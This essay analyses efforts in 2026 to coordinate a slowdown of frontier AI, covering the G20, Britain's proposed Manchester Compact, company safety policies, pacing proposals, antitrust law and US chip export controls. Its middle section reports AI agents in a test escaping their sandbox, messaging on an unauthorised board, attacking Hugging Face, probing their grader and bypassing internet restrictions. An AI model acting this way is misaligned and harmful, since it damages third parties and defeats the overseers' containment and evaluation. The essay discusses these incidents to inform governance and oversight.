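The G20 brings together 19 large countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and the African Union. Taiwan, where TSMC makes AI chips, is not a member, and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, takes part only through the European Union. The group has no permanent staff and no inspectors.

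Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none used the language of race or rivalry when discussing AI governance. He takes this as evidence that countries can keep cooperating on AI while they compete elsewhere. But diplomats rarely call each other rivals in a text they must all approve, and during the same years the United States stopped selling its most advanced chips to China.

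In September 2026 the United States, which held the G20 presidency, persuaded ministers to endorse its Carolina Principles. These advise governments to write rules for particular sectors, avoid creating new AI regulators, and count the cost of delaying useful products. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, reports that every member backed the principles, including China and Russia, and that they bind nobody. (The unanimity had some help. The United States had announced that it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during its presidency, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*.)

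Leaders are due to adopt the principles near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The government that proposed them used forum shopping successfully, voting against the UN's scientific panel and then winning agreement on its own text at the G20.

Even at the ministers' meeting, some participants wanted more than light regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, cited a wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for international standards. InfoCom also reports that in June the American government temporarily stopped two Anthropic models from operating, on security grounds. So the government will intervene at home when it is worried enough, and it objects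 mostly to rules made by others.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
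- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are the most practical, because outsiders can check whether a company has reported an incident or given the experts access. The first describes the desired result, but no developer knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems. None of the four limits how fast AI advances, and Burnham has not proposed a penalty for countries that ignore them.

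Prime Minister Andy Burnham relied for his warning about AI on a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors concluded that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

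Inc. Russia gives a fuller account of their reasoning. At Anthropic, AI did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check them, and a mistake those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of AI. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn too late what those models can do.

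The directors admitted that much of their evidence came from the companies' own estimates, and that shortages of chips or training data could slow progress. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat the letter as a forecast, and to want the second and third guardrails, which would give governments better evidence than the companies' self-assessments.

The institute plans to publish draft international standards before the Miami summit. Inc. Russia reports that the standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, leaders would then sign the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

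A year is a short time in diplomacy, but AI can advance a lot in that time. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling in under five months by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If it keeps doubling every five months, the tasks will be about five times as long by the time leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act.

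The American position is the largest obstacle, because the G20 works by consensus. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. But a modest compact need not contradict the Carolina Principles, which discourage new regulators, because experts at existing institutes could do the checking. The principles also encourage governments to work with companies in vetting new technology. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports that Burnham had earlier announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure, so the two governments are still cooperating on some of the same dangers.

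The compact could also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* reports that the G20's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text in October 2026, and that the American secretary of state blamed the wars that some members were fighting.

### Declarations, and whether it takes a crisis

Critics are right that the summits produced declarations without obligations. No summit text requires any government to restrain a developer, and ministers did not keep a specific promise they made at Seoul. In a prisoner's dilemma, such summits would be nearly worthless.

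The summits' defenders can argue that without Bletchley, Burnham might have had no institute able to test frontier models and warn him about them, and no foreign counterparts to offer its help to. If governments are in something like a stag hunt, the information from such tests is useful. But it does not show what the other side intends, and in New Delhi the American government said openly that it would not accept global rules.

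Chesterman thinks weak commitments can be useful. He notes that human rights law began, by design, with broad membership and shallow commitments. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two main treaties based on it didn't take effect until 1976, 28 years later. A similar wait would put binding AI rules in the 2050s.

In a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis, and he doubts that goodwill could bring it about sooner. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, and Chesterman objects that the states and companies with the power to act have no common plan and may have little reason to make one.

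The pattern of institutions following disasters is real, but a list of those institutions omits the disasters that no institution followed. The Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and Chesterman counts the Montreal Protocol, which followed no comparable disaster, as a case of swift action. So a crisis isn't sufficient for coordination, and it isn't necessary when the remedy is cheap enough. AI restraint doesn't look cheap, so his rule that institutions follow disasters may still apply to it.

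The events of 2026 fit his argument only loosely. In July OpenAI's agents attacked real companies, and within two months the G20's ministers endorsed lighter rules. Burnham's appeal came days after a cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. These incidents may have been too small, or governments may learn mainly from attacks on themselves.

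Preparation before a crisis may matter as much as the crisis's size. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping them deal with it. The IAEA already existed, and its experts had written guidelines on both subjects that negotiators could turn into law. The safety institutes could prepare similar guidelines for AI by agreeing now on what counts as an incident, whom a developer must tell and how soon.

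## Agreements among AI companies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. For example, this might apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

If every developer kept such a promise, the race would end before its most dangerous stage. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has never named one that met both conditions. In November 2026, its chief executive and president wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they wanted an industry in which many companies can succeed, which seems hard to reconcile with dropping out to help one of them.

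### Promises up to 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and share good practice, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models and about worrying new capabilities. Companies give up little by cooperating in this way, because none of them has to slow down its AI development. A company that learns how somebody tricked a rival's model into explaining how to make a poison can fix its own model.

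Also in 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a more demanding scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would also pause related work until someone found adequate precautions. No group of companies adopted the scheme, although individual companies began to promise to pause some of their own work if their models failed such tests.

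At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included all the leading American developers and, eventually, three Chinese companies, but not DeepSeek. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds.

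METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published policies by the end of 2025. None of the twelve was Chinese, though three Chinese companies had signed. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and took six more months to finish it. Publishing a policy did not guarantee that a company would follow it promptly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google said it was keeping its commitments.

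*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria, many drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best scored 35% and the worst 8%. These scores measure what the companies wrote down, and a company with a poor document could still be careful, but outsiders have little other evidence to judge by.

Each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep its commitments by setting the thresholds high. Anthropic welcomed the commitments at the time of the Paris summit but said governments would have to enforce openness about the plans.

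### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. A developer that keeps such a promise while its rivals continue training gets the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, so companies soon allowed themselves exceptions.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also committed to disclosing any such change publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy already allowed something similar, and Google DeepMind warned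 in its policy that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took them too.

These clauses can be defended as conditional cooperation, which sustains restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a threat to relax safeguards only deters rivals that would mind if others relaxed theirs. The clauses also make every company's safeguards depend on the least careful company. Suppose that without them, each of six companies would independently have a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards through the year. If all six relax as soon as one does, the chance that they all keep their safeguards is still 0.9⁶, or 53%, but in the other 47% of cases all six companies' safeguards weaken, instead of usually just one or two companies'.

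In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The usual defence of this change, which may be right, is that when a careful company stops, a careless one takes the lead. But the promise now applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead, which is when slowing down would hurt it least. Leaders in the race model described earlier behave in much the same way.

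A conditional promise is still more believable than an absolute one that the company would probably have broken. But it works only if companies can tell what their rivals are doing, and these companies had no way to do that.

### The Hugging Face attack and the first pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, recounts that about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Nearly all of them ran on an unreleased research model. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. METR investigated and concluded that the attack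 seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the grader worked.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An agreement that relied on developers to report their own accidents would therefore have been no use during that week. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April.

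AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the government to help make a joint slowdown possible, but neither promised to slow down nor asked their employers to. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures by the next day.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That is a good reason if the developers are in a stag hunt, where each needs to know that the others are worried too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

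Within weeks, two companies had unilaterally paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could secure its systems. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

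OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Its leaders say the pause had "a real competitive cost", but they give no figure.

These pauses confirm that a company can stop on its own, but they don't show that it would do so before an accident. OpenAI had just attacked another firm by mistake and had many selfish reasons to fix the problem, including lawsuits and embarrassed customers. It also began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. The public knows the length and scope of each pause only from the company's own announcement.

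### "Dario is right"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a broader request, for AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also argued that every frontier company should behave as if the attack had been its own accident.

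By pacing he meant giving safety work time to catch up, and he said explicitly that he did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
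- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators address the problem that the conditional promises left open. A company does not want a rival inspecting its code, but both companies might trust the same outsider. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

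*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals answered within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, the only part of the three replies that anyone could later check.

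Musk soon qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would help with misuse by customers but not with Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on an unreleased model.

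Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. He distinguished refusing to make better cars from refusing to sell faster ones before they are safe. However, Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test.

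### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors.

The challenge was fair, because the statements of 12 September prove little without action. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made a related objection from the other side of politics. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not want the industry to police itself, even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

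The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that an Anthropic lobbyist publicly promised to revise it. One of the points to be revised was whether federal rules would override state laws, which large companies often want.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would not apply to a start-up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, still thinks that rules written for firms with large legal teams help those firms keep competitors out. He may be right,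 but only about companies that are large enough to reach the thresholds and still behind the leaders.

UA.News also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters distrust the industry. In any case, a company can profit from a rule that also benefits everyone else, as DuPont expected to when governments phased out CFCs.

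### A voluntary accord and more releases

On 29 September the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. A company could do all three without slowing its AI development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

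The accord did bring in a wider range of companies. Meta had agreed to outside scrutiny two weeks after Zuckerberg declined to support pacing, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the other signatories. Amodei welcomed the accord, but he argues that even one company breaking a voluntary promise is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

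The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

These releases don't quite prove that the September consensus was empty, though critics understandably took them as proof. The companies had said they would moderate the pace of development, not stop it, and a model released in November may have finished most of its training before the consensus. To know whether development had slowed, one would need to compare how fast capabilities improved inside the companies before and after September. Hardly anyone outside the companies can do that, so the public sees only the releases.

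### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei answered part of Sacks's challenge on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest case so far of a company slowing down before something went wrong.

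Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than a hundred to follow, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time. It says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by January.

A six-week delay matters more when a developer's lead is small. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up almost half of its lead, and a rival that kept going would get most of the benefit. But investors don't seem to have minded. Actualno reports that Anthropic's share price rose 5% on the day of the essay, eleven days after the company sold shares to the public.

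The company is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The length of the wait matters. If a company finishes a much better model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days for the newest model to help build its successor, while a 90-day wait leaves only 30, though the previous model can keep working throughout. A 14-day wait is mainly useful for finding out whether the rule is workable. Any such law would also need to define "much better model" well, or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

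### Two proposals

Amodei's essay sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's practices. Companies would also have to observe the waiting period just described. Finally, an agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its capabilities.

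A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their statement. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure capability | Thresholds that an agency would set | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
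| What a company must show | Safety and security that match the model's capabilities | At the first threshold, that people can monitor the model |
| Limit on speed | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much better model helps build the next | None specified |
| Limit on aligned AI | None specified | Yes, relative to people |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
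| Who can stop a company | The government | Not specified |

The two agree that AI capabilities should not advance faster than safeguards. OpenAI's leaders go further and would limit even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because they think people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Such limits address part of the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence even though AI systems do what their owners want.

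OpenAI is also more specific about measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, and if that probability rises to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. When the probabilities vary, the calculation uses their geometric mean. Developers have found that models with lower perplexity tend to be generally more capable. Perplexity is also quick to compute and falls smoothly as models improve.

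Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each developer divides text differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/16. If one treats it as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, though both models predicted the word equally well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that different methods of calculation make the figures hard to compare, according to UA.News. Companies could solve this by testing on the same secret text and averaging over characters instead of tokens.

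Two larger problems would remain. Much of what makes an AI agent dangerous, such as persistence and skill with tools, comes from training after the stage that perplexity measures best. And no level of perplexity obviously corresponds to "as smart as people". Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than fairly small language models at predicting the next token, yet nobody would have called those models superintelligent. Altman and Brockman say that companies should use perplexity alongside other tests, but comparisons between models and people would have to rely mostly on those other tests.

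Their first safeguard, a threshold based on monitoring, may be the more useful idea. It would require a company to show that it can still tell what its model is doing before it builds a stronger one. Researchers can now often read the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but Brockman warned in November that this reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

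The proposals differ greatly on enforcement. If a company passed a threshold without the required safeguards and kept training, Amodei's plan would let an agency order it to stop. Under OpenAI's plan, the other companies might learn about it, and each would then have to decide whether to keep training too.

This seems to reflect different ideas of what has gone wrong. Altman and Brockman complain of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". That is the problem in a stag hunt, and their decision to publish OpenAI's own perplexity figures is a sensible if small step towards solving it. Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply, which is the right answer to a prisoner's dilemma. But OpenAI's leaders also worry that careful companies will fall behind careless ones, and shared information alone won't prevent that. They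 may have left enforcement for later, since Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September. He described the new proposal as a high-level idea, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Amodei's plan gives the government much more to do, but he wants its rules to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed them would still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness. This counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company writing rules to protect itself would probably want compliance to protect it in court.

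Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, supports most of these principles but doubts that they would be enough. He thinks a company could satisfy a risk assessment rule with a document that gave regulators very little information. His example is Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. The major developers already test their models, and he asks what would ensure that the results have consequences. He also reports that the embedded evaluators have not received quite the access that companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

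Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pulls its rivals towards better practices. To lead such a race, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, and Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then reach superintelligence first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if everyone stopped together. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause in that case, which Amodei does not do in the essay.

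Some politicians think the proposal concedes too much from the start. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

Even if every company wanted to slow down together, an agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from agreeing to restrain trade, and the classic offence is for rivals to limit what they produce, which raises prices for customers. A pact to delay better AI models would limit output in much the same way and let each participant earn money from its existing models for longer.

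Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because the law doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is bad for the public. In Europe, carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to clean them more than the law required. Clubic reports that they were fined about a billion dollars.

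Lawyers disagree about how far such cases apply to AI. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their legal position harder to defend by talking about slowing down. He says they could have agreed to develop safety tests together, with any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also points out that the law tolerates restraints needed for a legitimate joint project. By that reasoning, agreeing to wait for the results of a shared test is legally much safer than agreeing to wait six weeks, even if the test takes six weeks.

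Fear of prosecution can discourage cooperation whether or not it is justified. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Altman, however, had said that OpenAI did not need one before working on safety.

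The phrase in Koenig's title comes from Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan, a Democratic appointee, also thinks existing law is enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

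There are narrower options than a full exemption:

- The government could publish guidance, as it did in 2014 when it told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. Similar guidance could cover dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, but the 2014 statement did not deal with limits on output or release dates.
- Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.
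- An existing law on joint research makes courts weigh a project's benefits and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection for a pacing agreement.
- Congress could pass a safe harbour for specific safety agreements, with conditions such as government supervision and an expiry date.

Only an exemption from antitrust law would give companies much certainty that they could legally agree to slow down. Guidance from antitrust agencies doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing, and a future administration can change it. But critics are right that a broad exemption would be dangerous, since executives who met to discuss release dates could easily end up discussing prices.

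A law imposing a waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that had never signed an agreement. This may be the best argument for Amodei's decision to spend November asking for legislation, after a September essay that put more weight on cooperation between companies.

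Such a law now has a better chance than it had in September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new majorities take over in January. They have not decided what they want to do about AI, and they would need Republican votes to override a veto from President Trump.

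## The United States and China

An American law that slowed frontier AI would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and President Trump rejects a slowdown mainly because he fears losing ground to China. Each government therefore bases what it will do alone partly on what it expects from the other. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, and since 2024 the two governments have also talked, on and off, about the dangers of AI.

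### The chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it usually refused applications. The official aim was to stop the chips from helping China's military. But weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated a much broader aim, which was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

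The Commerce Department's first rule restricting AI chip exports to China, issued in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department began limiting processing performance regardless of how quickly chips exchanged data, so Nvidia designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to license sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue.

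The H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but warned that China would then make its own.

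Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover Chinese companies renting time in someone else's data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

The Commerce Department's export control office tried to end this in mid-November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800,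 and the limit is about 750 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

The limit leaves enough computing power to train a model that was impressive two years ago, but not to keep up with the frontier. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and 750 similar chips could do that in about five months. They would need more than a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed with 16-bit numbers.

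According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre abroad if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Suppliers also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips may have a weak legal basis. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the export control office, BIS, had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to change the law. It now claims that providing this service to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council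 wrote the rule. The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured selling chips to China.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the export controls, so the evidence is indirect, and the most useful comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's chips. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. These accounts are consistent and fairly specific, though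 developers may prefer to blame a shortage of chips for any weakness in their models.

US export controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from building competitive models. DeepSeek trained V3, which was close to the best American models, on about 2,000 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. That average doesn't establish whether the controls slowed China, because without them Chinese models might have been just as far behind or might have caught up.

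The November rule could have a larger effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If China's computing power would otherwise double every year, losing a third of it would set China back about seven months, and losing the smuggled chips as well would set it back almost nine. This assumes perfect enforcement and no extra Chinese production, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The controls seem able to delay China by months rather than decades, which could still matter if AI is improving quickly.

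### Talks before 2026

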